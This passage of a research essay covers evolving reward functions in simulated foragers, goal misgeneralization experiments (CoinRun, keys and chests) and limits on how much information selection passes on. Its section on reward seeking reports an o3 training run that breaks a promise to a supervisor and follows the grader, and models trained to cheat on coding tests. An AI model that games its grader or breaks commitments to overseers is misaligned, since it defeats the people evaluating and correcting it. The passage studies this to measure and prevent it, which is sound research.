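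*Habitats* (Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama, 2026) uses no outside score. A language model writes reward functions as short programs, and a policy trains on each one. The system then scores every policy by every reward function. A reward function survives if the policy trained on it scores higher on it than every other policy and random behavior do. The final populations were 1.8 times as diverse in behavior as those from a simpler version, in which the language model mutated surviving rewards without an overview of the population. However, the system can't produce a mismatch between fitness and the agents' goals, because it has no separate measure of fitness.

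### The learner and what it inherits

The simplest design fixes the learning algorithm and lets only the reward function evolve. *Breaching the Bottleneck* (2024) gives a reason to be careful about letting the learning algorithm evolve too. Learning from reward alone is slow because everything an agent experiences has to pass through one number. If a mutation lets other information into the learning process and this helps, selection will keep it. After many such mutations, the agents may hardly depend on reward, and an experimenter might find a sensible reward function in the genome of an agent that no longer uses it.

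A small set of possible rewards also makes the search faster. The survey *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that near-exhaustive searches for good reward functions are slow, and researchers have used genetic programming, which evolves small programs, to speed them up. For a first experiment, two or three numerical weights are enough, and they are easy to interpret.

Agents can inherit network weights as well as a reward. *Neuroevolution Arena* (Ge and Cheng, 2026) fills a grid with cells that each have their own neural network, with a perception layer and a decision part. It compares evolving both parts, evolving perception while the decision part learns during life, and letting both parts learn during life while children still start from their parents' averaged weights. The two arrangements with learning reached higher fitness in training. When Ge and Cheng froze the networks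 and made them compete, the winner often depended on the network design and on which training run the competitor came from. Three runs per condition are too few to say which arrangement is best.

If children inherit what their parents learned, the experimenter needs a control that can show whether the learning was what helped. In *Inherited Learning in an Artificial Ecology*, Wu, Li and Yu (2026) simulate agents on a grid that rest, harvest or divide. Each agent inherits a table of how good each action is in each situation, and updates its own copy during its life. In the version with inherited learning, a child's table moves a step toward what its parent learned. In the control versions, it moves by the same amount in a random direction.

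With 512 of these steps per population, the agents filled at least 95 percent of the grid for a sustained period in all 20 runs. When Wu and colleagues made random changes across the whole table instead, this happened in 2 of 20 runs with one method and in none with another. However, about a quarter of the random change, by squared size, affected situations that no agent could ever be in. When they confined the random changes to the situations that the parent had learned about, 18 of 20 runs succeeded, though they took about three times as long as the runs with real learning. Inherited learning therefore helped, but much less than the comparison with the weaker controls suggested.

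### How to choose the parents

The obvious method is central selection. The program runs each agent's lifetime, ranks the agents by $F$, and copies the best ones with mutations. This resembles AI training in that someone chooses the score and applies it to every agent. The experimenter can also make selection as strict as they like.

In nature, nothing compares organisms' fitness and chooses which ones reproduce. *Darwinian embodied evolution of the learning ability for survival* (Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya, 2007) comes closer to this with simulated robots that could reproduce only by meeting and exchanging genotypes. A robot's chance of having offspring depended on how much energy it had when it mated, and the robots had no information about each other's fitness. The paper compares this method with central selection in simulation, then transfers the results to two real robots.

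An experimenter can also leave out the outer loop and reward agents directly for fitness, as *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* does. At every step, an agent receives a reward for each agent alive, including itself, in proportion to the genes they share. When it dies, it receives a final reward for the copies of its genes that will live on, with later times counting for less. The paper describes this reward as always aligned with fitness but does not guarantee that it is optimally aligned, so another reward might help agents learn better.

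The agents began by attacking everyone they met. Later they learned to spare their relatives, and eventually old, infertile agents let younger relatives eat them, which passed the family's food on to agents that could still breed. The best of these families quickly drove the best families from the evolution strategy extinct when they shared a world, although the paper points out that the evolution strategy was not designed for opponents that keep learning. Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, doubt that these results clearly show new kinds of social behavior beyond teams. They tried a related reward in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. Their agents cooperated when the benefit to the other player, multiplied by the share of genes in common,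 exceeded the cost, a condition biologists call Hamilton's rule. With three quarters of the genes in common and a cost of 1, the benefit had to exceed 1.33.

No animal could have such a reward, because it would have to count genes it can't see. But an experimenter can raise agents with this reward in the same world as agents with evolved rewards, and measure how much fitness the evolved rewards gain or lose by comparison.

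### A world without a selector

*Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2024) simulates a world in which nothing ranks the agents. A run starts with 50 round agents in a walled two-dimensional arena. Each agent moves using two motors, senses objects in front of it, and eats food by touching it. Each food item gives 1 unit of energy. An agent uses 0.001 units per time step to stay alive and more to move, so an active agent uses 0.002 to 0.003 in total and can live on one item for a few hundred steps.

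Two rules produce selection. An agent's chance of having a child at each step rises with its energy. Its chance of dying rises as its energy falls, and rises exponentially with age. A parent gives 40 percent of its energy to the child, which appears nearby. Agents that forage well therefore live longer and have more children, and nobody has to compute their fitness. Someone testing for mismatches would still need to measure fitness, and could decide beforehand to do so by counting each agent's children.

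The child inherits two numbers, which define its reward at each step $t$:

$$r_t = w_{\text{food}}\, n_t + 0.01\, w_{\text{act}}\, |a_t|$$

Here $n_t$ is the number of food items the child eats at that step and $|a_t|$ is how hard it drives its motors. The factor of 0.01 keeps movement, which happens at every step, from outweighing food, which is rare. The child has to learn everything else for itself. Its neural network starts from random weights and updates every 1,024 steps through PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

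Both of a founder's weights are close to zero. At each birth, the program adds random noise to each inherited weight and keeps the result between −10 and 10. The noise comes from a Cauchy distribution with a scale of 0.02, which looks like a bell curve with much fatter tails. Half of the changes are smaller than 0.02, but about one in eighty is larger than 1. As a result, most children have nearly the same reward as their parents, and a few have a very different one.

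The birth and death rules allow lifetimes of up to about a million steps, but the average agent in the standard arena lived for only 6,310 steps, enough for about six updates of its network. This short average lifetime matters when citing the experiment as an example of evolution shaping long-lived learners.

After about ten million steps, or 300 to 400 generations, almost every agent in all five runs had a positive food weight, and most of these weights were above 4. The movement weight was strongly positive in two runs and slightly negative in three. A slightly negative weight makes sense because it saves energy. Kanagawa and Doya guess that a strongly positive one helps newborns, who get a reward for moving around before they have found any food, though it can hinder adults who already know how to forage.

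Selection clearly produced the food result, because when Kanagawa and Doya applied a thousand mutations in a row without selection, the weights spread toward all four corners of the range. The split over movement is harder to interpret, because we might also see a two-to-three split if movement hardly mattered. But when they moved the food supply around the arena, the movement weight was mostly negative in all five runs, so selection can act on it.

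The world also has to be hard enough that agents with poor rewards struggle to find food, but not so hard that the population dies out. In a smaller arena with the same food supply, even agents with poor rewards found enough to eat, so agents lived for 120,668 steps on average and their food weights stayed only slightly positive. When Kanagawa and Doya doubled the energy agents needed to stay alive, nine out of ten populations died out within about a million steps, and when they doubled the energy needed to move, all ten did.

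They then added a second food with its own evolving weight. It was either poor food, worth 0.2 units of energy, or poison, which took energy away (the paper gives the loss as 0.4 in one place and 0.6 in another). Agents could tell the two foods apart, so sensible weights were possible. The weight for normal food again became large and positive. The weights for poor food and poison were both unstable. The weight for poor food ended up anywhere from negative to positive, and the weight for poison was positive in most runs.

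Evolution gave the agents a reward for poisoning themselves, but this is a less clear case for the possibility reading than it first appears, because the reward probably did them little harm. They had a larger reward for normal food and survived anyway, and Kanagawa and Doya compare the variety in the minor rewards to differences in taste. The default reading is about strong optimization, and selection on the poison weight looks weak. It's also unclear how much poison the agents wanted to eat. The weight only determines what their learning reinforces, so their behavior has to be tested to find out what they pursue.

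### Adding predators

*Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2025) adds a second species and a larger arena. Each agent now inherits four weights: for eating, for moving, for seeing prey and for seeing predators. The last two count more the closer the animal is. A prey agent with a negative weight for seeing predators has something like an inborn fear of them.

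Over roughly 500 generations of prey, fear evolved in three of five runs. In the other two, prey evolved a positive reward for seeing predators and a strongly positive reward for seeing other prey. Kanagawa and Doya suspect that living in groups protected these prey and made individual fear less necessary. In one run, the prey split into two lineages after about five million steps. One gathered in groups, while the other stayed apart, swerved away from predators, and later became the larger lineage. When predators had bigger mouths and so caught prey more easily, prey evolved both more fear and a stronger liking for other prey.

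Kanagawa and Doya also replaced the predators with pitfalls that never moved and took 10 units of energy from an agent. They expected fear, but in all five runs they reported, agents evolved a *positive* reward for seeing a pitfall. Food tended to collect around the pitfalls, so approaching them was dangerous but beneficial overall. This is a good example of a proxy goal, because the outer loop attached a reward to pitfalls, which went along with food. Moving the food elsewhere after evolution stopped would test the change reading.

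The reported results leave out runs in which a population died out. Getting five results took seven runs in the pitfall world and thirteen in the predator world with the most food. Leaving out extinctions is reasonable for studying which rewards evolve, but the success reading is partly about whether populations survive, so an experimenter testing it would need to count them.

### The sweet-food model in numbers

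It helps to have one model simple enough to work out by hand. The numbers in the sweet-food model from here on are calculated from its assumptions, and nobody has run the model as an experiment.

The simulation has two foods, sweet and plain. In the ancestral environment, a sweet meal nourishes with probability 0.9 and a plain meal with probability 0.1. In the changed environment, these probabilities are 0.3 and 0.7, a milder change than adding a sweet food that never nourishes. An agent eats T meals in its life, and its fitness is the average number of those meals that nourish it. As before, some agents inherit a reward for sweetness and others a reward for nourishment. Agents pass on their reward unchanged and leave offspring in proportion to their fitness.

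While it is learning, an agent eats both foods equally often. Half of its meals then nourish it in either environment, because 0.9 and 0.1 average to 0.5, and so do 0.3 and 0.7. After that it eats only the food that its reward favors. Learning from a sweetness reward takes 2 meals, one taste of each food. Learning from a nourishment reward takes 20, because the body responds slowly and a single meal can mislead. If learning takes L meals and the favored food nourishes with probability p, then for any life of at least L meals:

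fitness = 0.5 × L + p × (T − L)

For a life of 100 meals spent entirely in one environment, this gives:

| Inherited reward | Ancestral environment | Changed environment |
|---|---|---|
| Sweetness | 0.5 × 2 + 0.9 × 98 = 89.2 | 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 98 = 30.4 |
| Nourishment | 0.5 × 20 + 0.9 × 80 = 82.0 | 0.5 × 20 + 0.7 × 80 = 66.0 |

In the ancestral environment, agents with the sweetness reward leave about 9 percent more offspring than agents with the nourishment reward. If the two kinds start out equally common, the ratio after 50 generations is about 67 to 1 in favor of sweetness. Without learning times, the two rewards tied and the outcome was random. Now the outer loop reliably selects sweetness, which is the optimal reward $r_A^*$ for this learner in this environment by the formula of Singh and colleagues. But in the changed environment, newborns with the sweetness reward get less than half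 as many nourishing meals as newborns with the nourishment reward.

The result depends entirely on one reward taking 2 meals to learn from and the other taking 20. If both took 2, they would tie again. In an actual simulation, the learner would determine these numbers, and the experimenter should measure them before evolution starts.

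## Measure what the agents pursue

In the sweet-food model, the experimenter wrote the agents' reward and can work out their behavior by hand. In a richer simulation, the experimenter has a few inherited numbers and a large learned network, and neither plainly shows what the agent is pursuing. For example, the agents that evolved a reward for poison in Kanagawa and Doya's simulation may hardly have wanted poison. To find out, the experimenter has to watch what agents do in situations where the different goals they might have would lead to different actions.

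### Lost skill and redirected goals

Low fitness after the environment changes has several possible causes, so a loss of fitness alone doesn't show what the agents pursue. For example, three hand-written agents might each eat 100 meals in a changed environment where sweet food nourishes 30 percent of the time and plain food 70 percent. An agent that always eats plain food gets 70 nourishing meals on average, one that always eats sweet food gets 30, and one that can no longer tell the foods apart eats at random and gets 50.

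The best possible score in the ancestral environment was 90, so even a perfect seeker of nourishment loses 20 meals when the world changes. A score of 50 could come from a helpless agent or from a capable one that likes both foods equally. A score of 30 is more informative because it is worse than chance, and to score that low an agent has to recognize the sweet food and choose it. Even that doesn't show that the agent wants sweetness itself, since it may want nourishment and have learned early in life that sweet food provides it.

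High fitness doesn't prove that the goal is right, since learners rewarded for sweetness had higher fitness in the ancestral environment than learners rewarded for nourishment.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a formal way to separate the two kinds of failure. In a failure of capability, the agent does nothing sensible in the new situation. In *goal misgeneralization*, it keeps its skills but uses them for the wrong goal. Their test takes a record $\tau$ of everything the agent did and compares two explanations of it:

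$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R) \qquad\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The left-hand sum runs over possible goals $R$, where $p(\tau \mid R)$ is how likely the behavior would be from something pursuing $R$, and $\eta(R)$ is how plausible $R$ was before observing the behavior. The right-hand sum runs over *devices*, which are fixed rules that choose a move from what the agent observes, without any goal. An agent has misgeneralized its goal if it earns little reward and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is larger than $p_{\text{dev}}$ on average.

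Langosco and colleagues tried this on paths through a grid of 20 by 20 squares. One set of paths ran efficiently to the place where the goal used to be, and the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that a goal-directed agent had made them. Another set came from a policy that wandered at random until it reached the one route it could follow, and the probability fell to about 0.07. These cases are clear-cut because the researchers scripted the paths. They warn that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large worlds, and that a sensible list of possible goals is hard to write.

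The definition also doesn't settle how low a reward has to be to count as low, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out. In a simulation, the experimenter can settle this before the first run by choosing to measure every score against what a hand-written fitness-seeker gets in the same world. By that standard, 70 nourishing meals in the changed environment is a perfect score.

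### Choices that separate the candidates

One practical procedure starts with listing candidate goals before anyone has watched the evolved agents. The experimenter then builds situations in which maximizing fitness and pursuing each candidate goal require different acts, and writes one simple program per goal that is given the facts about the world and pursues only that goal. The experimenter puts the evolved agents and the programs in the same situations and compares their choices.

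For sweet-food agents that have a display counting their offspring, four situations are enough to separate three candidates:

| Choice | Fitness-seeker | Sweetness-seeker | Counter-seeker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweet food that never nourishes, or plain food that does | Plain food | Sweet food | Plain food |
| Plain nourishing food, or a lever that raises the counter without producing offspring | Food | No preference | Lever |
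| Two equally sweet foods, only one of them nourishing | Nourishing food | No preference | Nourishing food |
| Sweet nourishing food behind a wall, or nothing | Goes around the wall | Goes around the wall | Goes around the wall |

The last row is a skill check, because the same act serves all three goals. An agent that fails it can't get around walls, so its choices in other rooms with walls are weak evidence of its goals. An agent that passes it and then takes the sweet, useless food in 85 of 100 trials is a good candidate for goal misgeneralization.

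The agents also need a fair chance to learn which food does what. If the useless food looks exactly like the food their ancestors lived on, eating it shows only that they made a reasonable mistake. The experimenter can mark the foods differently and let the agents sample each one first. The choice between a frozen test and a fresh-learner test also matters.

### Keys, chests and coins

In 2019 Matthew Barnett proposed an experiment of this kind, partly as a model of human evolution. An agent moves through a maze that contains keys and chests. It picks up keys by walking over them. Walking over a chest while holding a key opens the chest and uses up both. The agent earns a reward only for opening chests.

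During training, keys are scarce and chests are everywhere. An agent that hunts only for keys does very well, since it will bump into a chest on the way to the next key. In the test, there are many keys and few chests. An agent that wants to open chests should now take a few keys and go looking for chests, while one that wants keys will keep collecting them. Barnett compared this to calories, which were scarce for human ancestors and which people still crave now that food is plentiful.

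He added two safeguards. The test maze should be much larger than any in training, so that an agent that navigates it well but opens few chests can't be merely incompetent. The experimenter should also compare the agent with two hand-coded ones, one using the best strategy for collecting keys and the other the best strategy for opening chests. If the trained agent behaves more like the key collector, it has probably learned the wrong goal. One reader expected the result to appear more readily if the agent could see only a small patch of maze around itself. An agent that saw the whole maze could easily learn to fetch the nearest key and then go to the nearest chest, which works in both settings.

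Langosco and colleagues built a version of this. Their training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and their test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. The trained agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though at most half the keys could be useful. Sometimes it got stuck trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen. Average reward was much lower in the key-rich mazes than in training. They described the behavior mostly in words and did not report Barnett's comparison with hand-coded agents.

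Langosco and colleagues' best-known experiment used CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for touching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right, against a wall. The agent trained on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps and became good at the game. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging enemies competently.

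They also measured how often an agent that could not see the coin would hit it by accident. The trained agent hit the coin somewhat more often, so it wasn't entirely indifferent to coins. When just 2 percent of training levels had randomly placed coins, agents pursued the coin far more reliably.

The agent could have learned to seek the wall at the end of the level rather than to go right, so the experimenters made that wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept going right. However, the *critic*, the part of the network that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest value to being next to the wall and hardly responded to the coin. Training had therefore produced two different proxies in one agent, and an experimenter who inspected only the critic would have misidentified the one that guided the agent's behavior.

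In another test, the agents learned to seek a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They went for the yellow gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, which excluded cases where the red line blocked the way. The training reward had never distinguished color from shape, so neither choice was wrong by that measure.

Other researchers have since repeated both the coin and the key experiments. Rohin Shah and colleagues reproduced the coin result in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level then found coins placed anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) retrained the standard agent and found it slightly better than a baseline at getting the moved coin, but noted that the advantage might come only from greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava. A score on the intended goal therefore needs to be accompanied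 by a separate test of skill.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, rebuilt the keys and chests task with a larger imbalance, putting 3 keys and 10 chests in ordinary mazes and 10 keys and 3 chests in test mazes. They checked that trained agents did well in the ordinary mazes, and also counted how many keys the agents carried in the test mazes. An agent can use at most three keys in a test maze, so carrying more suggests that it collects keys for their own sake. To find the best possible score in a given maze, their program tried all 21,600 sensible orders for picking up three keys and opening three chests. This is the kind of hand-coded expert that Barnett wanted, though they built it for a training method.

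A maze is *distinguishing* if an agent could pursue the proxy perfectly there and still do badly on the true goal. With ordinary training, the agents over-collected keys unless about 10 percent or more of the training mazes were distinguishing. The threshold was also about 10 percent in a maze where the agent had to find cheese that usually lay in one corner, but only about 1 percent in a third game, where the cheese usually lay on a dish. So the 2 percent that was enough in CoinRun is not enough in every game.

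A small calculation explains why such thresholds exist. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1, that a share $\alpha$ of training mazes are distinguishing, and that training stops once a policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average. A pure proxy-chaser loses nothing in ordinary mazes and at most 1 point in each distinguishing one, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, training can stop with the proxy-chaser in place. Every real outer loop is imprecise in the same way. (Abdel Sadek and colleagues mostly study a remedy, minimax-regret training, which seeks out the mazes where the agent falls furthest short.)

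### What Hubinger proposed to measure

Also in 2019, Evan Hubinger, who led the writing of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, listed several experiments that could show what goals trained systems acquire. Two of them fit a nested simulation well.

Hubinger called the first problem *objective unidentifiability*. The experimenter trains an agent in a world where several simple goals would explain the reward equally well, then tests it where those goals would lead to different behavior. The aim is to learn which goal the agent tends to adopt, and under what conditions. He guessed that agents would favor goals that are easy to pursue and simple to describe in terms of what the agent sees. He suggested varying the size and design of the network to see whether the favored goal changes.

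This experiment has to be run many times to be informative. Suppose sweetness, redness and nourishment all go together in the ancestral world. If a hundred runs end with about a third of the agents pursuing each, the learner isn't strongly biased toward any of them and chance decides. If agents end up pursuing sweetness in ninety runs, something about the learner or the reward favors sweetness, and an experimenter can look for it by, say, making redness easier to see. If they pursue nourishment in most runs even though nothing in the ancestral world required it, that would be evidence against the default reading. Shah doubted that knowing which goal the agents learn would be much use, because there are so many possible goals that ordinary training is almost bound to produce a wrong one. That objection is weaker for a simulation meant to measure how often training produces a wrong goal.

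The second proposal, *reward side-channels*, tests whether an agent's goal is internal or read from a signal in its environment. During training, the agent's observations include the reward for its previous step, given as a number. In the test, the experimenter changes that number so that it tracks something else. For instance, an agent rewarded for eating sweet food might see the number rise with every sweet bite during training, then with every bitter bite in the test.

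If the agent keeps eating sweet food, it has internalized the old goal and ignores the display. If it switches to bitter food, its goal refers to the display. If it eats at random, the change has confused it, and the experiment has measured only a loss of skill. Hubinger wanted to compare against agents that never see their reward and agents that see in advance the reward for each possible action. He also noted that the agent needs some memory to add up rewards over several steps.

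In a nested simulation, such a display could show either the inherited reward or the offspring count. Showing the reward tests whether the agent has learned to pursue its own reward signal. Showing the offspring count tests whether the agent has become a fitness-seeker in the narrow sense, one that will follow the counter even after it stops counting offspring.

### Changing beliefs and leaving the world alone

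Moving the coin or rewiring the display changes the world, and a capable agent may notice. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at the AI safety organization Apollo Research and at OpenAI instead changed what the agent believes about the world. They wanted to know whether language models try to please the *grader*, the automated process that scores their answers in training, or to do what their users and developers want. These two goals usually lead to the same answer during training, so ordinary behavior doesn't show which one a model has. Telling a model what the grader rewards doesn't work well either, because some models recognized the statement as a test and reasoned about what the testers hoped to see.

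So they trained the model further on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news stories and style guides, that describe a world in which the grader prefers one thing and, say, the company's leadership prefers the opposite. A second copy of the model got documents with the preferences swapped. The documents never show an AI acting on these preferences, because otherwise the model might just imitate it. If $R$ is the rate at which a copy does some particular thing $f$, the measure is

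$$R(\text{grader wants } f,\ \text{leaders want not-}f) \;-\; R(\text{grader wants not-}f,\ \text{leaders want } f)$$

A model that simply prefers $f$ does it equally often in both cases, so the difference is zero. A positive difference means the model follows the grader. Most comparisons used the difference in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of doing $f$, because a rate near 0 or 100 percent has little room to move.

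The documents must give the two parties opposing preferences. In early trials, the researchers changed the model's belief about only one party, and the method failed to find goals they had deliberately trained in. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that European law favored a certain coding style. It reasoned that the leadership must support the law, so it adopted the style. Stating that the leadership prefers the opposite blocks this inference.

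They then checked the method on three versions of an open model, one trained to please the grader, one the users and one the leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure identified the right party each time. On three other sets of tasks, it slightly favored the grader over the users even for the model trained to please users. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training of that model, which had leaned toward the grader to begin with. That is plausible, but the method still missed a known answer in one part of the check.

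The main results come from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. In one task, the model promises a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then finds that it needs the tool to finish the job. The rates of breaking the promise were:

| Stage of training | Grader wants the task done, leaders want honesty | Grader wants honesty, leaders want the task done | Difference in log-odds |
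|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | about 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | about 4.2 |

The late model already broke the promise about 87 percent of the time before it saw any documents. It changed its behavior because it came to believe that the grader wanted honesty. In a separate check on the open model, Redwood Research's training had led some versions to cheat on coding tests. Those versions sided with the grader by 86 percentage points on one style question, compared with 33 for the original. In the same comparison on another model, Kimi K2.5, the figure rose only from 2 to 15 points.

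The o3 trend comes from one training run of one family of models. Højmark and colleagues also had to adjust their method substantially before it worked, so a result of zero on a new model might mean that the model did not absorb the documents. Within those limits, the results are good evidence that training against a score can, over time, make a model care about the score.

The same design works without memos for simulated foragers, or any other agent, that learn to predict what will happen as well as what to do. The experimenter makes two copies of a grown agent. One copy watches others eat and sees that red food leads to offspring while blue food tastes sweet. The other sees the reverse. Neither copy eats during this stage, so they learn these facts without forming a habit. Then each chooses between red and blue. If the first copy picks red 80 percent of the time and the second 30 percent,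 the 50-point gap is evidence that the agent pursues offspring over sweetness. A fondness for red itself would affect both copies, so it cancels out.

Planting a known goal is also worth copying. Before trusting the test on evolved agents, the experimenter should run it on some agents built to want sweetness and others built to want offspring, and check that it distinguishes the two groups.

### Scoring one run by another run's values

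The methods so far compare agents' goals with fitness, but Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that a second run of evolution would produce different wants calls for a comparison between runs. One participant in an online discussion of human values suggested testing this kind of claim on a small scale by evolving the same world twice and asking how much the inhabitants of the first run would approve of the second. The concern was that many sets of values could serve fitness about equally well, while a world that is excellent by one set is nearly worthless by another. The participant doubted that the test would work at present, and wasn't sure whether the difficulties came from toy worlds or from the question itself.

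The sweet-food model is simple enough to work through on paper. Suppose one run ends with agents that value sweet meals and another with agents that value nourishing meals. Each kind of agent starts from scratch and lives for 100 meals, with the learning times given earlier.

| Environment and run | Sweet meals eaten | Nourishing meals eaten |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestral, sweetness run | 99 | 89.2 |
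| Ancestral, nourishment run | 90 | 82.0 |
| Changed, sweetness run | 99 | 30.4 |
| Changed, nourishment run | 10 | 66.0 |

In the ancestral environment, the agents in each run do well by the values of the agents in the other. The nourishment-lovers would prefer the sweetness run's outcome to their own, because its agents learn faster. In the changed environment, each group would do much worse by its own values in the other's run, and the sweetness-lovers would lose more. They get 99 sweet meals in their own run and 10 in the nourishment run. By the nourishment-lovers' values, their own run scores 66.0 and the sweetness run scores 30.4.

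For real evolved agents, the scorer should use the goals found in the choice tests, since the inherited reward may be a poor guide to those goals. Scores also need a common scale, which could come from dividing each outcome by the best that the judging run could achieve for itself. The test only makes sense for agents whose goals are definite enough to write down.

### How the measurements go wrong

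The easiest mistake is to plant a proxy goal by designing the world so that agents are likely to learn it. If every coin is at the right-hand end, training rewards "go right" and "get the coin" equally, so it isn't very surprising when some agents learn to go right. Hubinger made this point about his own proposal and asked for more natural worlds. Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave the dish in their cheese game six input channels and the cheese only one, to encourage agents to follow the dish. That is a reasonable way to get a clear example for testing a remedy, but it can't show how often agents learn proxies that the designer hasn't encouraged. Planted proxies can therefore support the possibility reading but provide little evidence about the default one. To test the default reading, an experimenter could generate many worlds at random, fix the list of candidate proxies in advance, and count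 how often agents adopt any of them across all the worlds, including those with no interesting result.

An agent may also be too simple to have a goal. The sweet-food agent learned only a one-line rule, "eat the sweet one", so calling this a desire for sweetness is shorthand. Langosco and colleagues say that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization, in which a network runs its own search. Researchers disagree about whether that matters. Some hold that the danger requires only that an agent's skills carry over to new situations while its goals don't, whatever goes on inside the network. An experimenter can check for goal-like behavior by blocking the agent's usual path or starting it somewhere new. An agent that finds another way to the same thing is behaving as if it has a goal, while one that keeps pushing at the blocked path is closer to a device.

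Tests can also affect selection, as the lever would if it appeared too early. Even a little exposure can matter, since 2 percent of levels was enough to change what the agents learned in the coin experiments. The experimenter should test copies of agents, discard the copies afterward, and keep test scores out of the outer loop.

The experimenter can also cause this leak. Someone who sees the test results, adjusts the world and runs evolution again is selecting on those results by hand. Setting aside some test worlds that nobody looks at until the design is final prevents this.

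## Vary how much the outer loop can pass on

Once experimenters can tell what agents pursue, they can change features one at a time. Bandwidth is a sensible one to change first, because critics of the evolution argument think it differs hugely between a genome and a trained network. But people use the word for three different quantities, and a careless experiment changes all three at once. Each is measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.

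| Quantity | In the sweet-food model | How to change it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the inherited specification | A reward for sweetness might take 1 bit and a reward for nourishment 10 | Allow 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 bits, with the same senses and the same way of choosing parents |
| Information that selection adds per generation | How strictly the program picks parents | Keep the best half, eighth or hundredth of the agents, with the same specification |
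| Information that reaches the learner during its life | One number after each meal, or also taste, smell and the state of the body | Let the learning rule use more signals, with the same specification size and the same parents |

In the last row, a learner with more signals needs a longer inherited rule to use them. Every version should therefore have the same number of inherited bits available, even if some leave most of them unused.

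### How much a specification really holds

Counting what an agent could inherit is easy but misleading. Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, note that selection removes harmful changes from at least 7 percent of the human genome, or about 49 megabytes, enough for the text of about 80 books. They show that this way of counting is unreliable, using a standard model in which the effect of each position in a genome depends on every other position. In that model, a random genome of 5 million positions picks up only about 17 helpful mutations before any further single change does harm. Every position then counts as selected, so the method gives 10 million bits, even though nearly all of the sequence is still random.

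Similarly, changing any one of a simulated agent's thousand inherited weights might kill it, even though selection had shaped only a few of them.

*Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) uses a measure that suits simulations better, which is how far selection shifts the distribution of outcomes from what chance alone would produce. An experimenter can run evolution a hundred times with selection and a hundred times with randomly chosen parents, then compare what the agents inherit. If the bit for sweetness is on in all the selected runs and half of the random ones, selection has supplied 1 bit of information. If it is on in only three quarters of the selected runs, selection has supplied about 0.19 bits.

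Small contributions like this can add up. In one of their simulations, with 40 organisms and 1,000 positions, weak selection maintained 88 bits in total but less than a tenth of a bit at each position. An experimenter who inspected the positions one by one would have found almost no information at any of them.

Nobody knows what size of specification would match the human case. A commenter on *The heritability of human values* guessed that describing our inborn reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of pseudocode, and describing everything an adult wants would take millions or billions. If that is roughly right, the experimenter should test specifications much smaller than the policies agents learn, as well as ones large enough to hold a whole policy.

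### How fast selection can add information

Suppose the program keeps the best fraction $f$ of the agents and fills the next generation with copies of them. Even if every agent with a certain specification survives, that specification's share of the population can grow by a factor of at most $1/f$. In bits, this means:

$$\log_2(\text{share after}) - \log_2(\text{share before}) \;\le\; \log_2(1/f)$$

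When one agent in 1,024 carries a specification, selection must add 10 bits before every agent carries it. If the program keeps one agent in eight, selection adds at most 3 bits per generation, so spreading the specification to every agent takes at least four generations. Over 1,000 generations, selection can add at most 3,000 bits, about as much as 94 numbers stored at 32 bits each.

Yudkowsky applied this reasoning to animals in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*. If two parents have 16 children and one in eight survives to breed, the limit is again 3 bits. Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution: Postscript*, gives the general form, about $\log_2(N/2)$ bits per generation for $N$ children per couple, and adds that all of an animal's traits have to share this total. In a simulation, too, selection for the agents' speed or eyesight leaves fewer bits for their goals.

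Sexual reproduction can exceed the limit. In a model that the physicist David MacKay published in 1999 and repeated in a 2003 textbook, each position in a genome adds a little to fitness, and children get a random mix of their parents' positions. For a genome of $G$ bits, the mixing gives the children a spread in fitness of around $\sqrt{G}$. Discarding the worse half raises average fitness by a similar amount, and the next round of mixing restores the spread. A genome of 100 million bits could gain around 10,000 bits per generation, compared with about 1 bit with mutation alone.

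Worden considers MacKay's model irrelevant to real life because the effects of genes don't just add up. A cell needs every enzyme in a chain of reactions, so one bad gene can cancel out many good ones. This objection is fair for biology, but a simulated reward could easily consist of many small weights whose effects nearly add. If the outer loop also mixes the parents' weights, the experimenter can't assume the 3-bit limit holds.

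The bound holds only in certain cases. According to *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011), the link between the cost of selection and the information gained holds very generally without sex but fails with it. Hledík and colleagues proved a looser limit that holds either way. It equals the cost of selection times the population size, or twice that when selection picks both parents. When the program keeps the best fraction $f$, the cost is $\log_2(1/f)$ bits. With 1,000 agents and one survivor in eight, the cost is 3 bits and their limit is 3,000 bits per generation without sex. Real populations come close to that limit only when selection is weak. The 3-bit figure is the right guide when selection is strict and agents copy specifications whole.

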